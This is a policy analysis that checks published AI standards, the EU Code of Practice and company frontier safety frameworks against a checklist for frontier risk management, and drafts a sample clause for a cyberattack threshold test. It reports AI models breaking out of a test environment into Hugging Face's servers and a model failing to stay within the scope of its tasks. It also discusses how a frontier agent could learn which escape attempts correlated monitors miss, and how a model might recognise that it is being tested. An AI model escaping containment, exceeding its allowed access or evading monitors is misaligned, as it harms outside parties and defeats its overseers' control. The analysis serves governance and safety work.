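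An examination at that stage can lead to decisions the phone company never faces. By August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, Help Net Security reported. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that in September the company withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay within the scope of its tasks.

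The company that decides whether to delay or pause an AI system also bears the cost of doing so. A phone company that delays its assistant pays to run its call centre for another month, and a frontier developer that pauses may leave expensive chips idle while its rivals continue. This is a good reason to set the conditions for stopping before anyone knows the test results.

### Does the frontier need its own category?

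A critic can object that harm depends on use. Astra can't attack a hospital if all it can reach is a billing database, while a crude program that sorts job applications can damage careers. On this view, rules should depend on the application, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do, and the company that deploys the model should be responsible for it because it knows the setting. The critic can add that a separate frontier category would burden thousands of harmless uses to control a few dangerous ones.

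Some who accept the category also accept parts of this argument. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, says the boundary of the frontier depends on a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. It says the most pressing concerns involve crime, false information and critical systems, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. OpenAI likewise considers many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better addressed by system-wide measures than by tests of the model.

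However, application rules can't prevent harm that a model does before it is used in an application. No phone company or other customer could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Such rules also do little to stop thieves and hackers, who will ignore them. Even a conscientious customer can't inspect Astra's training or the security of its weights, but OpenAI can do so once for everybody.

The objection is strongest for bias, bad advice and most manipulation, where an identifiable company deploys the system and can usually correct it. The reply is strongest for training, internal use, theft and abilities that would let a single user do irreversible harm. Cybersecurity is harder to place, because the skills used to break into a system also help its owner repair it. The sensible control is often an application rule about who may use the model for what, but the developer is the one who can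 enforce it.

So a frontier category is justified, but it should be narrow. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes targeting only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. These points concern the automation of AI research, but the same restraint makes sense here. The case for restraint is stronger against a licensing system than against a list of what developers must test and record.

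### The checklist

The following needs come on top of ordinary assurance, so bias, privacy and fitness for a particular use are not among them.

1. Capability tests. The developer tests for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, with safeguards switched off, during training as well as before release.
2. Thresholds and risk criteria. Before seeing the results, the developer states which ones would trigger action and how much risk it will accept.
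3. Stage reviews. A named person or group decides on written evidence whether training may start, whether staff may use the model, and whether the company may release it.
4. Containment and monitoring. The developer attacks its own containment before a training run, keeps records that the model can't alter, and can stop the run within a stated time.
5. Limits on internal use. The developer records what the model can reach when staff use it, and sets limits that reflect its capabilities.
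6. Weight security. The developer names the class of attacker that its defences should withstand, and includes insiders and the model itself.
7. Safeguard tests. Skilled people try to defeat the safeguards, and their report explains how they dealt with the possibility that the model recognised the test.
8. Outside checks. Independent assessors examine the evidence with enough access, computing power and expertise to reach their own conclusion.
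9. Stopping and resuming. Someone has the authority to pause training or withhold a model, under conditions fixed in advance, and has to verify the remedy before work resumes.
10. Incidents and near-misses. The developer reports them, including those from training and internal use, and reassesses the model afterwards.

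## Checking published standards clause by clause

A gap analysis shows how far published standards meet the ten needs on the checklist. For each need, the analyst finds the closest clause and checks whether it meets that need.

Searching by subject works better than searching by keyword, because the drafters rarely wrote about "frontier" models. For stage reviews, for example, the nearest clause may cover when to repeat a risk assessment. The analyst notes the clause's scope and verb, then asks whether it applies as written, whether it specifies what to do, and whether someone else could check that it was done.

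A clause that passes on all three counts "fits". It "fits after interpretation" if it would pass once the analyst settles the meaning of a word or fills in a value that the drafters left open. The verdict is "missing" if the clause would pass only with an added duty. If analysts could add duties, a generous reader could find everything on the checklist in a sentence about managing risks. A recommendation can at best fit after interpretation, because someone first has to make it binding, for instance in a contract.

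Here are two entries for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard:

| | Stage reviews | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Someone decides, on written evidence, about training, internal use and release | The developer tests for dangerous abilities with safeguards off |
| Nearest text | Clause 8.2: assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Clause 6.1.3: management approves the remaining risk | Control A.6.2.4: define and document how to verify and validate the AI system |
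| Applies as written? | Yes | Yes |
| Says what to do? | Not until "significant changes" has a definite meaning | Only in general; the developer chooses what to verify |
| Can someone else check? | Yes, from dated assessments and approvals | Only that some verification took place |
| Verdict | Fits after interpretation: starting training, giving staff access and release all count as significant changes | Missing: looking for dangerous abilities would be a new duty |

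Two people should score the clauses separately and then compare their scores. If they disagree about what a clause requires, a developer and its auditor probably will too.

### What the documents contain

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assign roles, set risk criteria, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. It also determines its role in relation to an AI system, for example as producer, provider or customer. An annex adds controls, such as those on event logs and the responsible use of AI, and the organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the standard's listed objectives include accountability, transparency and having enough AI expertise.

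ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 provide only guidance. Their risk-management cycle begins with setting the scope, context and criteria, and organisations record and review their work throughout. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, ISO/IEC 23894 lists possible sources of risk, such as a complex environment, hardware problems and a lack of transparency. To work out what could go wrong, organisations can use market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts. They should also consider how well their controls work and how those controls might fail.

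ISO/IEC Guide 51 is mainly for committees that write safety standards. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. The guide's method starts from a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and continues until the remaining risk is acceptable. Designers should first make the product itself safer, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions last. By analogy, keeping dangerous biology out of an AI model's training data is near the top of this order, and relying on terms of use is at the bottom.

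NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations using it specify why they are developing a system, what features it needs, who has a stake in it, and which settings matter. NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement, comes closest to the checklist. It suggests planning, before developing highly capable models, how to test them for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also suggests having a plan for halting development, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and recording near-misses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the profile also requires independent external assessors under specified conditions, but the profile's actions are only suggestions.

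The European Commission states that the European standards in preparation focus on high-risk systems. In 2024, its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the Commission's request excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, but that the standards should work for high-risk systems that contain such a model. If a company built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's Astra, the standards would therefore cover the tool but not how OpenAI trained Astra or protected its weights.

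The JRC expected the risk-management standard to require providers to test their safeguards, using suitable metrics and thresholds, to show that they work. It also expected requirements on which events a system logs, how people oversee it, and how providers choose measures of accuracy. It thought some controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family could apply to cybersecurity.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first of these standards to gain legal effect. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that follows the standard for a high-risk system is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which covers matters such as design control, testing procedures, data management, monitoring after sale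 and an accountability framework, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. OpenAI could use EN 18286 for a recruitment tool of its own, but this would create no presumption that it meets its separate duties as the developer of Astra.

The Commission didn't rely on ISO/IEC 42001 here because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's. The JRC advises caution about international AI standards more generally because they tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company might rate a biased decision as a minor risk because it costs little revenue, even if someone loses a job as a result. This problem would be more serious for the most capable AI systems, because most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection with the developer.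 The JRC adds that documents containing only guidance can't be used for presumption of conformity, which would rule out ISO/IEC 23894.

### The results

Each row below shows whether, and how well, the standards cover the central duty of one need on the checklist. "Interpret" means "fits after interpretation". "Missing (scope)" means that the European standards address the subject, but only for high-risk systems. Most of the European standards are still drafts, so their column is based on the Act, the Commission's request and the JRC's account of what they should contain.

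| Need | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | NIST framework and profile | European high-risk standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for dangerous abilities with safeguards off | Missing | Missing | Missing | Interpret | Missing |
| 2. Set risk criteria before seeing results | Interpret | Interpret | Interpret | Interpret | Missing (scope) |
| 3. Review training, internal use and release | Interpret | Interpret | Missing | Interpret | Missing |
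| 4. Attack the containment before training | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 5. Limit what the model can reach in internal use | Interpret | Missing | Missing | Interpret | Missing |
| 6. Name the attacker that weight security should withstand | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 7. Have skilled people try to defeat the safeguards | Missing | Interpret | Missing | Interpret | Missing (scope) |
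| 8. Give independent assessors enough access | Missing | Missing | Missing | Interpret | Missing |
| 9. Fix the conditions for stopping in advance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Interpret | Missing |
| 10. Report incidents and near-misses, including in training | Missing | Missing | Missing | Interpret | Missing |

No clause fits as written, but fifteen of the fifty entries fit after interpretation, eight of them in the NIST column. NIST's profile is therefore a sensible place to start when drafting frontier requirements, even though it is not binding. Much of the work would be turning its suggestions into requirements, each with a definite test, a deadline and a record.

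Some of these verdicts could have gone the other way. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for using AI systems according to their intended use. This can limit internal use if the company's statement of intended use lists the data and computers the model may access, but a stricter reader would say that requiring such a list adds a new duty. The standard also has the organisation plan how it will inform a system's users about incidents. A model that escapes its sandbox during training may not have any users yet, so the last entry in that column is "missing".

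ISO 31000 works for banks and chemical plants because it prescribes no particular test, so a defender of the existing standards could object that this comparison counts flexibility as a fault. That flexibility is a good reason not to rewrite ISO 31000. But it also means that a developer could follow the standard while doing everything on the checklist or almost nothing, and an auditor would have no clause to cite against a developer that did almost nothing.

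### Why the clauses fall short

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, offers the fullest explanation. It reviews the literature on five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For each stage, it compares established standards with frontier practice and lists the unresolved problems and who is best placed to address them. By design, it proposes no solutions.

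They sorted the problems into three kinds. Some come from a lack of scientific or technical consensus, such as how to keep capability tests valid as models improve. Others arise where frontier AI conflicts with or challenges established risk management. For example, developers use capability thresholds, whereas safety engineers usually set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The rest are implementation failures, where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. Standards already tell organisations to consider foreseeable misuse, for instance, but most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

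Drafters have to wait for research only on problems that come from a lack of scientific consensus. None of the ten problems that the paper lists under planning is of this kind. Five are conflicts with established methods and five are failures of implementation. Under analysis, where developers test models and estimate risks, five of the eleven problems come from a lack of consensus. A committee could therefore write requirements on scope, roles and criteria set in advance now, but it would have a weaker basis for requiring one method of estimating risk.

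These counts are only a rough guide. The researchers say an area may have a short list of problems because people have explored it less, not because it is in better order. They also left out monitoring, recording and reporting, and excluded security from their review of mitigations, so the paper barely covers several needs on the checklist.

Five assumptions behind the standards explain most of the failures.

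**A known intended use.** Risk assessments normally begin with what a system is for. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, according to draft European Commission guidelines of May 2026, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act if its intended purpose matches none of the sensitive uses listed there.

Suppose OpenAI sells Astra as a coding assistant. An assessor who starts from that purpose would test whether the code works and perhaps whether it is secure, but would miss Astra's ability to break into other people's systems. Guide 51 partly deals with this because it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes using a capable coding assistant for hacking. It helps less with abilities nobody expected. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly where a model's abilities depend on its instructions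 and tools.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines whether it produces, provides or uses an AI system. These roles overlap when OpenAI's engineers use Astra to write code for training its successor, because OpenAI is then doing all three. A rule that the producer must warn the customer about a model's limits then has little force, because no outside customer receives the warning or can complain about it.

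The line is also unclear at the other end of the supply chain. If a phone company fine-tunes Astra on its own customer calls, it has changed the model and become partly a producer, but it can't see how OpenAI trained the original. Each company could reasonably expect the other to test whether fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no standardised way to list such dependencies or divide responsibilities when companies set the scope of an assessment.

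Engineers in a chemical plant can go through a process one part at a time and ask what happens if there is no flow, more flow or less flow. This technique, called a hazard and operability study, works well because the plant is a bounded system. The engineers have a drawing of it and know what each part should do.

A frontier agent can affect systems that the diagram leaves out. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a diagram of their test environment would have shown the models, their tools and their sandbox, but probably not another company's servers. The boundary would have marked only where OpenAI meant the models to act. Developers' own frameworks don't fully solve this problem either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many of them focus on a model's capabilities and address less systematically what its setup and connections allow it to do.

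**A stable risk category.** The AI Act regulates systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). Most products fit into the risk-based scheme easily enough because, like a spam filter, they keep the same purpose.

Astra can be in several legal categories at once. A company could use the same weights to filter spam, which is not a high-risk use, and to rank job applicants, which is. OpenAI could also greatly improve Astra's hacking ability without changing the spam filter's legal category. The draft guidelines described by Mondaq prevent one kind of evasion by treating connected AI systems as a whole if their combined purpose is high-risk. But the category still depends on purpose, and a dangerous ability may not be part of any declared purpose.

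**Harms whose likelihood can be estimated.** In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* takes from earlier research. Nobody has to fly an aircraft for billions of hours to check this. Engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two independent parts each fail with a probability of 10^-5 in a given hour, and only the loss of both is dangerous, the probability is:

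10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

Suppose two monitors watch a frontier agent and each misses one escape attempt in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both monitors are copies of the same model, an attempt that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the figure could be close to one in 100. Unlike an aircraft part, the agent may also have learned which attempts the monitors tend to miss and choose those, which could push the figure even higher.

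Some frontier risks are easier to estimate than others. Researchers have begun to break cyberattacks into steps, establish how often each step succeeds without AI, and estimate how much an AI model helps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes work that applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. Loss of control has no comparable historical record, so if a standard required a precise probability, the figure would mostly be a guess.

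### Projects under way

New projects could in principle fill the gaps, but neither of the main committees appears to have one specifically for general-purpose or frontier models. No title on ISO's list of SC 42 standards and projects, as it stood in June 2026, names either. The closest projects on the list are these:

| ISO/IEC project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to 22989 and 23053 | Adding generative AI to the terminology and to the machine-learning framework | 40.60: voting on the enquiry draft has closed |
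| 42102 | Framework for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems | 40.20: voting on the enquiry draft has begun |
| TS 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI systems | 30.20: committee consultation has begun |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | 20.00: project registered |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality assessment of generative AI systems that take and produce text | 20.00: project registered |
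| 25870 | Data elements for reporting AI system incidents | 20.00: project registered |

The stage codes run from 10, for a proposal, to 60, for publication. The projects closest to publication are mostly descriptive, while those on red teaming and incident data, which would be more useful for the checklist, have only started. Judging by its title, TS 25568 will be guidance, so it is unlikely to add requirements. Singapore proposed TS 42119-8 to set standard approaches to testing generative AI, including benchmarks and red teaming, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). That could give drafters a common test method. But testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen requires different questions and experts from testing whether it answers well.

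Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, reports that Europe's JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 under development in July 2026. It names 17 of the 35 as major projects. These include projects on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and even the skills of people working on AI ethics, but none is about general-purpose or frontier models. One of the other 18 projects under development might touch on them, though a subject this important would probably be listed as major.

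The law allows such a project. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, provides for standards on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had chosen to try out its code of practice first.

### What carries over

Existing standards are still useful to a frontier developer. The checklist behind the table left out everything that ordinary assurance already covers, and many of the clauses on those topics apply to a company that trains frontier models.

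The clauses on responsibility are probably the most useful. An auditor can check them by asking who may stop a training run and then checking with that person. The basic division of work doesn't need to be new. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one part of the EU's code for general-purpose models, separates overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. According to the analysis, the code's measures on responsibility reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

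Documentation practices carry over too. Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of the risks they have identified. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends that it also record the methods, scope and assumptions behind each entry, and what has changed between versions. For example, OpenAI had assumed that its models trained without live internet access. When a model gained limited access in September 2026, such a register would have shown which risk assessments depended on that assumption, so that staff could redo them first. A hospital or a bank could use the same format with different entries.

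Regular review applies just as well to AI. IEC 31010, the standard on techniques for assessing risk, calls for independent review of an analysis and for comparing predictions with what happened. A frontier developer could check whether the abilities people found in a model after release matched its pre-release test results. If outsiders regularly got more out of the models than the company's testers did, the company would have a reason to give its testers more time, better tools or more computing power.

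A frontier standard can therefore be short. It can refer to ISO/IEC 42001 for roles, records, internal audits and corrective action, and use its own clauses for the checklist. Developers already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to build a second management system, and the committee's few frontier specialists could work on the tests, thresholds and containment that no standard yet covers.

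## Finding usable requirements in codes and company frameworks

When writing the missing clauses, drafters can adapt many sentences from the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and from the frontier safety frameworks that developers publish. These texts aren't standards, but they deal directly with frontier models and are the closest to the checklist.

To adapt a sentence, the drafter marks every term that two readers could understand differently and every decision left to the developer, then replaces each one with a definition, a number, a date or a record. If little of the original sentence remains, it was probably a statement of intent.

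### The safety chapter of the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into measures. It uses "Signatories will" where an ISO standard would use "shall", so the verb is easy to convert.

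A signatory starts by writing a framework. It must set "trigger points" for quick tests during development, which can depend on time, training compute or who has access to the model. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". A standard could use that wording almost unchanged, because an auditor can compare two versions and check whether the changelog explains the differences.

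Next, the signatory identifies risks. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, so one vague paragraph might be enough. A standard could instead require at least one scenario for each type of attacker, setting out the steps from using the model to causing harm.

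In the analysis, signatories test the model and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". Capability thresholds alone don't provide this estimate. But the Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", and two companies could give that score to very different risks. After release, signatories must normally give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An auditor can check whether a signatory met the 30-day limit, but not whether it gave access to an adequate number of evaluators.

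The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Its risk tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin, for example because testing may have missed some of the model's capabilities. Signatories "will only proceed" with development, release or use if they find the risks acceptable. This is the most important promise in the chapter, although each company sets its own criteria. A company can also update its framework at any time, so it could raise a tier after seeing a bad result and explain the change in the changelog. A standard could close this loophole by requiring companies to apply the version in force when the test began.

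The measure on safeguards is weaker. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which is very close to "sufficiently strong", a phrase that the ISO/IEC drafting manual bans. The security measure is much better. A signatory must set a goal "that specifies the threat actors" its security should withstand, including insiders. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't specify these. But a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

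Some of the code's reporting measures already read like parts of a standard. Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on examples the company picked. After a serious incident, the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

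The table applies the verdicts from the gap analysis to the chapter's measures. "Interpret" again stands for "fits after interpretation".

| Need | Closest measure | Verdict | What a standard has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for dangerous abilities with safeguards off | 3.2, 7.3 | Interpret | Test conditions and dates |
| 2. Set risk criteria before seeing results | 4.1 | Interpret | The date from which the tiers are fixed |
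| 3. Review training, internal use and release | 4.2 | Interpret | The points at which the developer must decide |
| 4. Attack the containment before training | None | Missing | The whole duty |
| 5. Limit what the model can reach in internal use | 7.1 | Missing | A limit; the measure only covers describing the use |
| 6. Name the attacker that weight security should withstand | 6.1 | Fits | Nothing essential, but the list should include the model itself |
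| 7. Have skilled people try to defeat the safeguards | 5.1 | Interpret | A meaning for "sufficiently robust" |
| 8. Give independent assessors enough access | 3.5 | Interpret | The number of assessors and the extent of their access |
| 9. Fix the conditions for stopping in advance | 4.2, 7.2 | Interpret | The results that make a risk unacceptable |
| 10. Report incidents and near-misses, including in training | 9.3 | Fits for serious incidents, missing for near-misses | A duty to report near-misses separately |

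NIST's generative AI profile also covers eight of the ten needs, but only with suggestions, whereas signatories have promised to follow the Code. The two needs that the Code misses concern the period before release. Its full risk assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, and until then the developer can rely on quick tests at points it chose itself. The experts finished the Code a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so unsurprisingly it gives containment little attention.

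The chapter's most common qualifier is "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", giving an auditor little to check against. The legal analysis published by the European Commission shows how to do better by turning Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, into a detailed checklist. Under one of the measure's provisions, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. For the rest of the chapter, drafters could start from a template framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which draws mainly on the Code and includes example wording and placeholders.

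### Who signed, and how the Code stands now

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the total overstates its reach. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta aren't on the list. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to a note by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

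The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code just before that date. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some questions were about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

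The replies could show drafters how developers understand words like "adequate", but the Commission hasn't even named the companies it asked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics were also complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement. There is still little public evidence of how the Code's vaguer measures work in practice.

### What company frameworks add and leave out

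The October 2025 Oxford-led comparison by Ziosi and colleagues also covered ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The five company frameworks connected findings to decisions better than the standards did. Meta's thresholds, for example, determined whether to stop development, withhold a model, or release it. Anthropic assigned a set of protections to each of its safety levels, which it modelled loosely on the American levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

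Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran deeper tests if it found any. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but has no such screening stage. Some frameworks also included testing by outsiders, which risk-management standards rarely mention.

The frameworks' omissions matter just as much to a drafter. Even the companies that indicated what they meant by risk left room for interpretation. OpenAI explicitly used marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and Microsoft seemed to use the same idea. The choice of baseline can determine the result of an assessment, because a model may help a novice much more than a search engine does but barely more than last year's models did.

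Few companies justified their thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the same level meant the same risk in different fields. If a model completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to estimate how many people would use the ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The frameworks rarely included these estimates or explained how companies combined the results of several tests.

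The researchers' main recommendations for a future standard follow from these gaps:

- Define risk and, if it is marginal, the baseline.
- Give reasons for each threshold and connect it to likelihood and severity, so that levels in different fields are comparable.
- Specify what triggers deeper analysis or the involvement of outside experts.
- List in advance the decisions that a result can lead to.
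- Evaluate the risk before and after applying safeguards, and deal explicitly with what remains.

These would still need work before they could be requirements. A developer could comply by giving a bad reason for a threshold, so a standard would have to specify what the justification contains, such as the baseline, the scenario and the evidence for each estimate.

A clause in the medical-device standard needs less work. It lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the two devices could affect hazards. Meta and Anthropic both used comparisons with other models to decide how much testing to do, but Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether either company evaluated the differences in this way. A drafter could replace "device" with "model" and keep most of the rule.

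### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave phrases such as "we may consider" less credit than "we will". One researcher first assessed three of the areas and another first assessed governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

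Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
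| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column is the most useful to a drafter because it shows where a company has already written a good provision. Governance has the most of these. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. There are also good provisions on testing. Anthropic tied the frequency of its tests to both time and compute, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

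In other areas there is almost nothing to borrow. No company had a real process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none combined probability and severity in a statement of how much risk it would accept. None set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. All twelve scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, a gap the Code partly fills with its 30-day limit.

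The scores depend heavily on the criteria. The researchers, who belong to the non-profit SaferAI, took these from an earlier proposal that several of them had co-written, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore means that its document contained about a third of what these researchers think such a document should contain, not that Anthropic did a third of what is necessary.

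A document's grade is also weak evidence of how the company behaves. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the test report its framework had promised. Another company might test thoroughly and publish little. Even a promise that a company keeps can achieve little, because frameworks earned credit for having a threshold and the grading method couldn't detect one that was far too high. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this grading, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Only an audit of what a company does could settle such differences, but the documents are the right thing to grade for someone looking for wording to borrow.

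### Frameworks that have changed since

Several of these documents are already out of date. The Oxford memo used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, although version 3.0 had appeared on 22 September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025).

Anthropic's change was much larger. The twelve-framework assessment graded version 2.2 of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one under which it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The new policy added a published roadmap for reducing risks and regular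 risk reports that outsiders would review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Because company frameworks can change, a drafter should record the version and date of every sentence borrowed, and save a copy.

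### Converting one sentence

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a good candidate for conversion because the company has used it. In September 2026, OpenAI explained what it meant for Astra to have reached the threshold. The table covers the main phrases of that explanation.

| OpenAI's words | What they leave open | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "the right tools and access" | Which tools, and how much computing power | At least what any user or employee can get |
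| "previously unknown security flaws" | Unknown to whom | Not in any public database when the test starts |
| "many" | How many, and out of how many | A number out of 20 |
| "well-protected systems" | Which protections | All security updates and multi-factor authentication |
| "without a person guiding each step" | Whether a person may guide some steps | No human help after the start |

The replacement for "well-protected" comes from Meta's framework, which gave those two protections as examples of best practice. OpenAI also wrote that it "now" believed Astra met the threshold, so the company itself decided when the evidence was sufficient. The draft below replaces most of that discretion with a count. "Stage review" means the same as in the checklist.

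> **Autonomous cyberattack test**
>
> Before each stage review of a trained model, the developer shall have the model attack 20 target systems on an isolated network. An independent assessor shall choose the targets. Each target shall have all available security updates and require multi-factor authentication. The developer shall switch off the model's safeguards and give it at least the tools, time and computing power that any user or employee can get. Nobody shall help the model after the test starts. An attack succeeds if the model gains administrator control of the target by using at least one flaw that was not in any public database when the test started. The model reaches the threshold if two or more attacks succeed. The developer may also declare, on other evidence, that the model has reached it. The developer shall record the model version, the resources provided and the result of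 each attack, and keep the full logs for five years. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer shall not proceed to the next stage until the person responsible for the review has confirmed in writing that the safeguards the developer's framework requires at this threshold are in place.

Two successes may seem a strange reading of "many". Suppose the committee decides that a model is dangerous if it can break into a quarter of such systems. On average that model would succeed five times in 20, so five looks like the natural trigger. But if the attempts are independent and equally difficult, the model would score four or fewer, and pass, about 41% of the time. With a trigger of two, the chance of missing it is:

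0.75^20 + 20 × 0.25 × 0.75^19 ≈ 0.024

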